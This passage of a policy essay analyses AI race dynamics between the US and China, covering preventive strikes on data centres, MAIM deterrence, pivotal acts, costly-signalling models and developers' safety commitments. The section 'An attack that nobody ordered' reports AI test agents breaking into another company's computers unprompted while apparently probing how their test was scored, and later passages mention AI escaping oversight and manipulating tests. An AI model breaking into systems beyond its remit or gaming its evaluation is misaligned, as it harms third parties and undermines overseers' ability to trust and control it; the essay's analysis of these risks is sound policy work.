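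This is a good reply to anyone who holds both beliefs, but it does not show that China would attack. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that even a limited strike on the United States could lead to nuclear war. They cite a war game about AI in which the countries that were behind regularly fought the leader, but players don't face the consequences of a real war. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive early research and then copy the results, in which case bombing American laboratories would destroy what it hoped to steal.

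Researchers at RAND generally think a war over AI is possible but unlikely. In July 2025, Mueller and three colleagues published an article on six ways AI could cause the next big war, "and Why It Probably Won't". In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash identify the variables that push states towards preventive war and apply them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI sums up their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". It adds that explaining to politicians how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but could also convince them that they can't let a rival build it first. Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. That is difficult for the United States, because its AI companies attract investors by promising that the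 technology will change everything.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger that is unclear and perhaps distant.

Americans have begun to discuss such attacks in public. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government rehearse a decision to act against a Chinese AGI project, including what would justify intervening and what form the action might take. If China made a surprise breakthrough, the report says, the government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres before AGI existed. It also says that AGI would not automatically bring dominance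 and that its arrival may be hard to observe, which are both reasons to hesitate before attacking. The OECD's database of AI incidents carried an entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), which left out most of the report's conditions. Officials in Beijing who saw only that title might reasonably conclude that influential Americans wanted to attack, and might not notice that the think tank does not speak for the government.

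Data centres have already been attacked for other reasons. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third commercial data centre, in Bahrain, was hit, according to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). The strikes were part of a wider conflict with the United States, so they are weak evidence about whether a state would start a war over AI. They show that fairly cheap weapons can reach such buildings.

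### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the danger of attack could itself discourage a race. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Since a bid would probably fail, states have little reason to make one. They think the leading AI powers are already in roughly this situation, because sabotage is relatively easy. A rival could quietly spoil a training run, attack the project's computers or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres.

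The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, under which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could retaliate. But a state practising MAIM has to act before its rival has harmed anyone, while nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see.

As AI Frontiers describes it, the plan has four main safeguards. Rivals would talk to each other and verify what they could. They would develop effective means of sabotage, so that bombing was not their only option. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also watch each other's progress closely.

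Before attacking, a state has to judge both how close a rival's project is to superintelligence and what the project is for, since the trigger is a bid for dominance and not AI research in general. The second judgement may be harder because frontier AI is in the "dead zone" where civilian and military work look alike. Some projects would also have a mixed purpose. A company might start building superintelligence to sell it and a government might take over later, so spies would find no plan for dominance until shortly before the project was finished.

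### Can rivals see well enough?

AI Frontiers argues that states probably can't tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. They would watch chips and data centres, but better algorithms could matter as much and are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for considerably less than American companies spent on theirs, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress could also come in a burst that is over before intelligence agencies understand it. The work is spread across at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites. And a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence has probably also learned something about how to build it, so the rival can't tell whether the spying is meant for reassurance or theft.

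Underestimating and overestimating a rival's AI progress are both dangerous. If American agencies missed a breakthrough, China might become dominant before anyone could respond. If they saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistook this for a superintelligence project, they might sabotage something harmless. The second error is especially plausible because China plans to spread AI through its whole economy, which takes many chips.

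False alarms would be common even with good monitoring, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose an agency reviews its rival every month, and the rival is on the verge of superintelligence in 1 percent of those months. The agency detects this 90 percent of the time and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other months. Only about 15 percent of its alarms would then be genuine, and it would raise about three false ones in five years. For most of its alarms to be genuine, it would have to raise false ones in fewer than about one in 110 of the other months.

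If the chance that the rival is close is 15 percent and the other figures in the opening example stay the same, the expected benefit of attacking falls from 12.5 to about 4. A missile strike with an expected loss of 10 would be a mistake, but secret sabotage with an expected loss of 2 would seem worthwhile, even though the alarm was probably false. So states are most likely to act on bad evidence when they expect to lose little by acting and can deny it.

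AI Frontiers also warns of a preemptive spiral, in which a state may strike its rival first because it expects the rival to attack once the state appears close to superintelligence. The rival can work this out too, so each has a reason to hurry even if neither wants to dominate. A state might also understate its progress to avoid sabotage. If the rival discovered the deception, it would trust later reassurances less, including true ones.

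*Superintelligence Strategy* says that states need ways to tell destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that nobody disables a data centre that only serves consumers. It suggests that AI could eventually help with inspections. It also draws attention to the point at which AI takes over AI research and each system helps build the next, which it calls an intelligence recursion. This is a better warning sign than a large data centre because it is closer to what rivals fear. But AI already does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, so it may be hard to say when the recursion began. Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence against the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

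The most persuasive part of that defence is that the temptation to sabotage exists whether or not anyone writes a strategy around it. If China is ever convinced that an American project threatens its survival, it will consider sabotage even if it has never heard of MAIM, and it would be better if the two governments had already discussed the limits. This is a good argument for talks but a much weaker one for advertising the threat, which might make an anxious rival hide its work.

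### Would sabotage work?

Cutting the power to a data centre or hitting it with a missile would stop the work there almost at once, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Stopping the whole project is harder, because its owner can keep copies of the model elsewhere, its researchers still know what they learned, and a large company can move the work to other machines. Mueller thinks crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take far more than a few small strikes with low casualties. If the United States has a twelve-month lead and each attack sets it back four months, China would need three successful attacks just to draw level, and American defences would probably improve after the first.

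Past efforts to stop rivals' nuclear programmes offer some evidence. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to build a bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them fairly quickly. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Sabotage delayed some of these programmes without ending them. The United States and China can now both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which none of the three targeted countries had at the time.

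Delaying a rival's project might be enough for a state that expects to catch up, or for one that believes superintelligence is only months away and wants time to negotiate. But an attack that caused only a brief delay would leave the victim angrier, more secretive and more convinced that it needs superintelligence for its own protection.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, assesses MAIM. Mueller cites it for a difficulty with retaliating in kind. A state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own project to destroy its rival's more advanced one. If China sabotaged the leading American project and the United States did the same to a Chinese project two years behind, China would have gained from the exchange. To deter the attack, the United States would have to threaten something worse than destroying Chinese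 AI, and the worse the threat, the less likely China would be to believe it.

Secret sabotage has another drawback as a deterrent. A developer whose training run fails for no obvious reason may assume it made a mistake, in which case the sabotage won't deter it from seeking dominance. Or it may blame a rival for a failure caused by a bug. Training runs for large models go wrong often enough that either error is plausible, and a developer that has read about MAIM will probably be quicker to suspect sabotage.

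### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller groups ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into three strategies. Each can make a rival more likely to attack or better able to do so.

| Strategy | How it discourages an attack | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | The attack will probably fail | A developer that can survive sabotage may seem free to seek dominance |
| Threaten | The attack will cost too much | Forces that can retaliate can also strike first |
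| Reassure | The rival is content to leave things as they are | Openness and shared technology may help the rival attack |

A developer can protect its AI projects with defences against missiles and hackers, concealment, and spare capacity spread across many places. It pays for all this in advance, and a rival can look for whichever part is still weak. Companies may refuse to pay if they don't think an attack is likely. Most of these measures would not help the developer attack anyone, so Mueller regards them as relatively harmless. But the developer could also try to protect itself by destroying the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. The rival would then have trouble telling defence from aggression, and the distinction may no longer be worth making.

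Threatening retaliation is cheaper for the United States and China because both already have powerful armed forces. Such threats work best against a large attack, which could plausibly provoke a devastating response. Nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over one ruined training run. A government could announce exactly what would make it retaliate, but its rival might then do everything just short of that. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. No country could bomb American data centres anonymously, but investigators might never identify a hacker or a bribed employee. Putting data centres near civilians would make threats more believable, because an attack would probably escalate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead recommend moving them away from cities, because they want attacks on AI projects to stay limited. This would save lives in a conflict, but it might also make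 a conflict more likely by making an attack seem less serious.

Reassurance means persuading a rival that it has less to fear from peace than from war. Mueller cites Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 partly because their prospects without one looked so bad. A rival that already distrusts a country will notice whatever fits its suspicions, and will give more weight to the country's actions than to its words. Promised rewards must also be believable. Mueller thinks benefits work best when they continue over time but depend on good behaviour, because the rival then has something to lose by attacking.

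The sharpest conflict is between protecting data centres and giving rivals the reassurance MAIM depends on. A developer can leave its data centres vulnerable so that a rival knows it could stop a bid for dominance, but this also invites attack. If only one side hardens its facilities, the other may think it is preparing such a bid, and if both do, MAIM no longer deters anyone. Mueller notes that deliberately making American AI vulnerable would be hard because it is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies.

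Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on resilience, so that it avoids disaster however the technology develops, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also criticises MAIM and proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Resilience is the better approach for anyone who thinks, like Fearon, that the first superintelligence would not be decisive, because a country that can absorb a surprise doesn't need to attack at the first sign of one. It is much less attractive to someone who thinks a country could not recover from losing the race.

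Some measures help whichever strategy a government chooses. Mueller recommends learning to identify attackers, removing obvious weak points, and discussing shared risks with the other side. Being able to identify attackers seems especially valuable because it reduces both the temptation to attack in secret and the chance of blaming the wrong country.

### Plans to stop everyone else

Some people concerned about AI safety have considered using force for a different reason. They worry that even if one developer builds a superintelligence that does what it should, a careless developer may soon build one that doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that the first developer would therefore have to use its system for a "pivotal act" that prevented everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was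 destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, which he offered as an illustration, not a plan.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions: Negative Consequences and Fallacious Arguments* (2022). Critch's concern was that the intention does harm long before anyone can carry it out. If a laboratory means to use its AI to shut down all the others, both those laboratories and governments have good reason to fear its success. They will be less willing to share safety research with it and more eager to finish first. The laboratory's good motives make little difference, since rivals can't verify them and would object to the shutdown anyway. The plan also harms trust within the laboratory, because people who are prepared to overrule the rest of the world may have trouble settling their own disagreements about when to do it.

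In the earlier model of two developers, such a plan increases the loss from holding back while a rival races. If the first-strike advantage is 0.5 and that loss rises from 0.5 to 2, restraint is the better choice only when mistrust is at most 0.20, down from 0.50. A developer that had been willing to hold back might therefore start racing against a laboratory it believed to be entirely benevolent.

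Critch did not deny that somebody has to stop dangerous projects, but thought it a mistake to assume that a single developer must do it by force. A developer with advanced AI could instead show governments what such systems can do, help them write and enforce rules, and leave force to institutions legally entitled to use it.

Yudkowsky's side can reasonably reply that governments may act too slowly. Suppose four careless projects remain after the first safe superintelligence appears, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. Waiting three years for legislation would then carry a 46 percent risk of catastrophe. With only one project and a 1 percent annual chance, the risk would be about 3 percent. Estimates of the danger vary at least this much, which is partly why the two sides disagree so strongly about waiting.

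The events of 2026 don't settle whether governments would respond in time, since Washington acted against particular models but set no general limits. One part of Critch's argument doesn't depend on how fast governments respond. A laboratory's plan to carry out the act frightens others as soon as they learn of it, but the plan helps only if the laboratory wins, its AI is safe, and the act succeeds. The laboratory could try to keep the plan secret, but former staff could reveal it and its emails may end up in court.

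Leaving the decision to the AI would not solve this. An AI that follows its makers' wishes would still look like their weapon to other countries. If it used its own judgement about which projects were too dangerous, no government could negotiate with the people who would normally be responsible. Rivals would have to trust its values and accuracy, including its ability to tell a careful project from a reckless one, a distinction people find very difficult to make.

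Using force to uphold an agreement is different from a pivotal act. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce an international ban on large training runs. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes threats that support clear safety standards from preventive strikes, which become tempting partly because no such standards exist. Under an agreement, a developer would know what might provoke an attack and could avoid doing it, but might still be attacked because of faulty intelligence. Katzke and Futerman hope that explicit military threats would be unnecessary, because leaders who understood the danger would keep the agreement to avoid a race.

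### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another American company. OpenAI had not told them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored.

Hugging Face could have mistaken this for an attack by OpenAI. An intrusion by a developer's agents comes from the developer's machines, uses its most capable models and may involve many agents working together. A theft ordered by a competitor would leave much the same evidence. Investigators can trace an attack to the computers that launched it, but this no longer proves that the computers' owner intended it. To establish intent, they would need the agents' instructions and records of their reasoning, which belong to the company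 under suspicion.

In this case it was relatively easy to establish the truth. Both companies were in the same country, OpenAI had no obvious reason to attack Hugging Face, and outsiders examined what the agents had done. Had the agents broken into a Chinese developer's computers during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese officials would have found it much harder to believe that it was an accident. American officials would have had to either open a frontier laboratory's records to a rival or ask the rival to take their word for it. A message over the US-China incident channel would not have settled the matter, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message if caught.

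The precedent may also protect states that attack deliberately. Before 2026, a state that blamed its hacking on disobedient software would have sounded ridiculous. Now it could cite a documented case, and a victim that wants to avoid a war may be inclined to accept the excuse. This adds to Mueller's problem of identifying the attacker, because a government may know whose agents broke in and still not know whether the attack was intended, and so whether to retaliate.

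A developer can reduce the danger by keeping test agents off the internet and recording what they do in a form that outsiders can check afterwards. It can also report a break-in before the victim discovers it. An attacker that wanted to keep its access to a rival's computers would be reluctant to do this, so a prompt report is some evidence of innocence, though not proof.

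## How can a developer show that it is not a threat?

If a developer's AI agents break into a rival's computers, the developer will say it was an accident whether or not it was. All verbal assurances have this weakness, because a hostile party has at least as much reason as a harmless one to sound friendly. Game theorists call such assurances cheap talk. Talk can still help security seekers who trust each other fairly well and only need to agree to hold back together, but it does much less to reassure a developer that suspects a trick.

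A costly signal is an act that a hostile party would lose too much by imitating, which makes it evidence of benign intent. For the signal to work, a hostile party must stand to lose more from it than a peaceful one. If a peaceful company and an aggressive one would each pay a billion dollars to look peaceful, the payment does not show which kind of company made it. By contrast, a state that buys forts instead of tanks gives up possible conquests, which is a much greater loss to an expansionist state than to one that did not want them.

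Restraint exposes a peaceful state to attack. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe what offensive realists call a "Goldilocks problem". Even a benign state finds restraint too dangerous if it is insecure, while a hostile state that feels secure can behave well for a time and strike later.

### Kydd's two rounds

Andrew Kydd's answer, in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, is that benign parties can always find a first step of the right size. In his model two parties meet twice, and each chooses whether to cooperate. With the numbers that Yoder and Haynes use, the second round pays:

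| | Benign party | Hostile party |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2 | 1 |
| **It exploits a cooperative rival** | 1 | 2 |
| **Its rival exploits it** | −1 | −1 |
| **Neither cooperates** | 0 | 0 |

The first-round payoffs are the same amounts multiplied by a, so a is the size of the first step relative to what comes later. Let t be trust, the probability that the rival is benign. In a single round with these payoffs, a benign party would cooperate only if t is at least one half. Suppose t is lower, so both sides would race without a signal.

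Suppose benign parties cooperate in the first round and hostile ones don't. Anyone who cooperates is then taken to be benign, and if both parties cooperate, they do so again in the second round.

A hostile party could fake benign intent by cooperating in the first round. This would lower its first-round payoff by *a* whatever its rival did, from 2*a* to *a* against a benign rival and from 0 to −*a* against a hostile one. It could then exploit a benign rival in the second round and collect 2. The chance of meeting such a rival is *t*, so the second-round gain averages 2*t*. The hostile party won't try this if *a* is at least 2*t*.

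A benign party has the same prize in view, because reaching mutual cooperation in the second round is also worth 2. Its first step costs it less, however. It loses a if the rival is hostile but gains a if the rival is benign, so the expected cost is (1 − t)a − ta, or (1 − 2t)a. It will take the step if that is no more than 2t. Cooperation therefore separates the two types when:

2t ≤ a ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

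| Trust (t) | Smallest step a hostile party won't fake | Largest step a benign party will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Low trust calls for small first steps because a wary party expects its rival to exploit it and will risk only a little to find out whether it is wrong. Small steps can still be convincing, since a hostile party has little hope of finding anyone to fool and won't sacrifice much to try. But the range of steps that a benign party would take and a hostile one wouldn't is narrow. The benign party gains more from cooperating only if its rival cooperates too, and when that is unlikely, both types expect to lose almost the same amount by cooperating.

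That leaves little room for error. A developer that estimated trust at 0.15 would choose a step between 0.30 and 0.43. If trust were actually 0.10, every step in that range would be too big for a benign rival to match, and the developer would probably mistake the rival's failure to match it for hostility.

High trust brings a different danger, because the parties cooperate easily but learn little about each other's intent until the stakes rise. At t = 0.8, a benign party will cooperate without any signal, but a hostile one will fake any first step smaller than 1.6, and a step of that size matters more than everything after it.

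The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much an AI company's signal of restraint must cost to be convincing. A reckless company will spend up to the value of the prize multiplied by the chance that a show of restraint will win it. If it thought superintelligence was worth $1 trillion and a show of restraint had a 10 percent chance of winning it, it would spend up to $100 billion.

### The model in a laboratory

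Yoder and Haynes tried the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, at an economics laboratory at Purdue University. They ran 18 sessions and collected 8,046 observations. For each game, a computer paired the players at random and assigned each a type, benign or hostile. The players could not talk to each other, but they knew their own type and the chance that the other was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The second round paid up to a dollar, and the stakes in the first ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those in the second. Between rounds, each player saw what the other had done and could earn 50 cents by guessing the other's type.

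The predicted effects appeared. Hostile players imitated benign ones much more often when a cooperative first move sacrificed little, so benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when a was 0.2 but nearly 85 percent when a was 2. Benign players were also less willing to cooperate when the first round mattered most. As a result, pairs of benign players did best when the first step was of medium size, as Kydd's theory implies.

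The theory predicts that every benign pair will cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, but far fewer did. With the three levels of trust pooled, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40 percent, at a = 0.6. The rate peaked at 54 percent when trust was high. When trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate between 60 and 80 percent of the time, even with middling stakes. The results gave the least support to Kydd's argument that security seekers could reassure each other however mistrustful they were at first.

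Many players were too pessimistic, though caution about money may explain some of the failures. Benign players refused to cooperate in 43.4 percent of the first rounds where cooperating paid more on average. At high trust and a = 0.6, for example, cooperating was worth an average of 91 cents and refusing 65 cents. The players who refused also guessed the rival's type correctly only 65 percent of the time, against 79 percent for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes suggest that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people rather than a rational response to anarchy. If so, a signal that reassures one president or chief executive may not reassure another.

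Students playing for a dollar are an imperfect guide to governments. Officials may reason better, but they also face a harder problem. The students knew the exact payoffs and odds, which no AI developer does, and the experiment's "low" level of trust, one in three, is probably higher than many American officials would give China. However, real rivals can talk, explain a misunderstood step and try again.

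### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals to AI and distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does afterwards | Building facilities for testing |
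| Instalment cost | Over time, whatever it does | Continuing to account for the chips in a data centre |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover some later, depending on what it does | Investing in models that people can interpret |

CSET warns that signals can be noisy or unintended, and its own paper became an example. Helen Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board, and Sam Altman complained that the paper criticised OpenAI's efforts while praising Anthropic's. The board dismissed Altman a few weeks later.

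*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the hardest case for such signals, in which the United States is about to acquire AI strong enough to overpower its rivals and wants to persuade them that it won't. Sunk and instalment costs are nearly useless here. An aggressive United States would gain even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it was ready, so it would accept costs at least as high. Tying hands fails if the United States, once it has the AI, no longer needs to care what anyone thinks of it.

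They find reducible costs more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. The idea is ingenious, but current politics are far from allowing it. A stake that looks enormous now might also be trivial to a country with superintelligence, which might be able to take the chips back by force.

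A developer's intentions can also change after it signals restraint. Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors on most common tests. The company may have been sincere both times, but anyone who had used the first decision to predict the second would have been wrong.

Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about realistic cases, in which a rival is unsure whether dominance is possible and needs only enough reassurance not to attack. Even a signal that hostile parties sometimes fake can provide enough reassurance. Suppose a rival puts the probability that a developer is hostile at 0.6, and restraint is its better choice only if that probability is below 0.5. If 90% of benign developers and 50% of hostile ones would send a certain signal, seeing it lowers the probability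 to about 0.45, which is low enough for restraint.

### Promises and safety frameworks

A reckless developer would need only some staff time to publish a safety framework, so a framework is a real constraint only if abandoning it would seriously harm the developer. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training and remained among the leading developers, so the harm from withdrawing such a promise seems to be bearable.

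OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is voluntary, but California can penalise the company for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, found that the enforceable framework contains weaker commitments. The voluntary framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the enforceable one says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The enforceable framework also mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses internally, which the voluntary one covers. This is weak evidence of bad intent, because any company's lawyers would keep a binding document short. But it does suggest that rivals should give less weight to promises that appear only in the voluntary framework.

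OpenAI's safety committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, is a better signal. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI confirms that the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A reckless company would not want such a committee. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested delays and met no resistance. But OpenAI has not explained when or why the delays happened, and delaying an unimportant product by two days would barely hurt the company.

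A promise to spend money on safety does little to show a developer's intent if outsiders cannot check whether it is kept. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It disbanded the team leading that work within a year, and Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power. Outsiders could not check how OpenAI used its computing power, so making the pledge cost the company nothing.

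### Evaluators and rival testers

Admitting outside evaluators is a more promising signal because a developer with more to hide has more to lose. A careful company gives up some privacy and staff time, while a reckless one also risks having an outsider announce that it skipped its tests. Signaling in Kydd's model depends on this difference, so the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to accept in September 2026 are more informative than either company's promises.

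How much a developer shows by inviting outside evaluators depends on the terms. A reckless developer could easily do the same if it chose the evaluators, decided which projects they saw, and could dismiss them or veto what they published. Even honest cooperation has limits, since evaluators can examine only what the company records. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, and the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved. A developer in that position cannot prove that its systems are harmless, even if its intentions are good.

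Rivals could also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025 with models that were already public. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a further agreement. The deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026).

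Ehsan points to some likely obstacles. A company testing a competitor's model would learn where it breaks, and could use its answers to train its own model. A company that released a model after a rival had raised a red flag could also face liability, which Elon Musk called potentially "enormous". Liability is the most useful of these obstacles as a signal because it falls mainly on companies that ignore warnings, whereas careful and reckless companies both lose by revealing secrets. A neutral tester who wrote the same warnings would keep most of the benefit without giving a competitor the secrets.

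### Holding back a model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company considered a general release irresponsible. It instead gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences first, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts.

Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned from a general release. A company bent on reaching superintelligence first might have done the same, because its staff could keep using the model to build the next one while competitors could not learn from its answers. Withholding a model is therefore good evidence that a developer won't release dangerous tools carelessly, but it does little to show that the developer isn't racing. A foreign government outside the selected group might be more alarmed after reading 244 pages about a model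 that it could see as a weapon and could not examine.

Postponing training, or the use of a new model in research, is harder for a racer to imitate because the racer loses time by doing it. Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week training delay were signals of this kind, but they were probably too small, like a first step below Kydd's range. OpenAI also paused some training in the summer and restarted its largest run on 28 August, but the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, when even a reckless company would have had reasons to look contrite.

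### Sharing research

Safety research improves products and attracts recruits, so even a reckless developer has reasons to publish some. A publication is better evidence of its author's intent if it gives away something commercially valuable or admits a failure. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, found that Anthropic's report on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models disclosed several ways in which safety had got worse, but did so without drawing attention to them, beneath a reassuring headline. They saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Disclosing bad results is some evidence of honesty, because a dishonest company could have left them out, but a fully candid company would have presented them prominently.

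Joint work is harder to interpret. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three companies were cooperating. The same day, Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026) noted that the companies' worries about antitrust law were making many people suspicious of their motives. Within a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver.

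The lawsuit makes it expensive for developers to talk about restraint without making them much more convincing, because a sincere company faces the same legal bill as an insincere one. The sincere company also has more reason to stay quiet, since it would have said more. A narrow legal exemption would let developers spend their money instead on signals that distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones.

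A developer's restraint may also fail to reassure a foreign government that sees the developer as part of a rival state. Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as part of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. If Beijing still sees companies this way, it will want to know whether an American laboratory's restraint also binds the Pentagon, which it usually does not.

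### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the most demanding promise any frontier developer has made. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If rivals believed the promise in OpenAI's charter, a careful developer with a small lead could spend six months testing its system without fearing that OpenAI would use the time to overtake it. That would remove much of the pressure in the final stage of a race, which is the danger the promise was meant to address, according to the charter.

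OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A reckless developer could easily have made the same promise then, when AGI seemed far away, but keeping it could mean giving up the whole business. This is a pure example of tying hands, a signal that works by constraining the sender's later choices. It binds OpenAI only loosely, though, because OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful, is close to AGI and is ahead. A company that wanted to keep racing could always decide that one of these conditions had not been met. The clause might also tempt rivals to exaggerate their progress in the hope of getting OpenAI's help.

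It is no longer clear that OpenAI stands by its charter's promise to stop competing. The company's new principles of April 2026 omit the promise (Euronews, 2026). But the charter was still on its website in August, and OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to publish the charter as the principles it will use. Not For Private Gain had counted the promise among those that survived the restructuring, but by September 2026 the group was asking OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed and to say what it had done to prepare. The agreement requires OpenAI to warn the California Attorney General before consenting to certain changes in its mission or control, but does not list changes to the charter among them. In November, OpenAI praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, which is a reasonable argument but hard to reconcile with a promise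 to stop competing.

OpenAI could make its promise to step aside for a careful rival much harder to fake by letting an independent panel decide when the conditions hold, and by agreeing to forfeit something valuable if it ignored the panel. A company that never intended to step aside would refuse these terms. A sincere company might also refuse if it doubted that a panel could recognise a careful rival.

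### A pact that does not need trust

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes an approach that does not depend on anyone's sincerity. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two countries need to agree only about catastrophic risks. Neither gains from AI that copies itself without permission, escapes oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon.

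She would have Washington and Beijing agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of work must slow or stop when the signs appear, rather than negotiate how fast AI should advance. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, unusual jumps in computing power, and methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. Evaluators inside companies could watch for some of these, but she points out that this would not tell either government whether the other was complying. Since perfect verification is impossible, she wants cheating to be detectable and to carry consequences that outweigh the benefits.

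Suppose that a developer that cheats gains G if undetected and loses L if detected, and that the chance of detection is p. Complying is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)G. The penalty therefore has to exceed the gain if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and has to be more than nine times the gain if they catch a tenth.

The United States and China can already penalize each other by cutting off chips or minerals that the other needs, and that threat has helped to keep their trade truce since October 2025. But if G is lasting dominance, a government that succeeds in cheating may be impossible to punish. Its rival would then have to detect the project before it is finished, which is a strong argument for Wagman's early warning signs over a rule that applies only once a dangerous system exists.

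Two of her signs, automated AI research and attempts to manipulate tests, have already appeared to some degree, so negotiators would have to decide how much of each is too much. Each side would favour a threshold that only its rival's developers had reached.

A pact like this would do little to build trust even if it worked. A hostile government would comply as long as it gained nothing by cheating, so years of compliance would reveal less about its intentions than one sacrifice that nobody could have forced it to make. Wagman's approach is still safer between countries that trust each other very little, because Kydd's range is then so narrow that they could easily miss it. They could use both approaches, starting by exchanging information about one warning sign and moving on to limits on training only if each side found that the other's reports were true.

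## Does more openness calm a race or speed it up?

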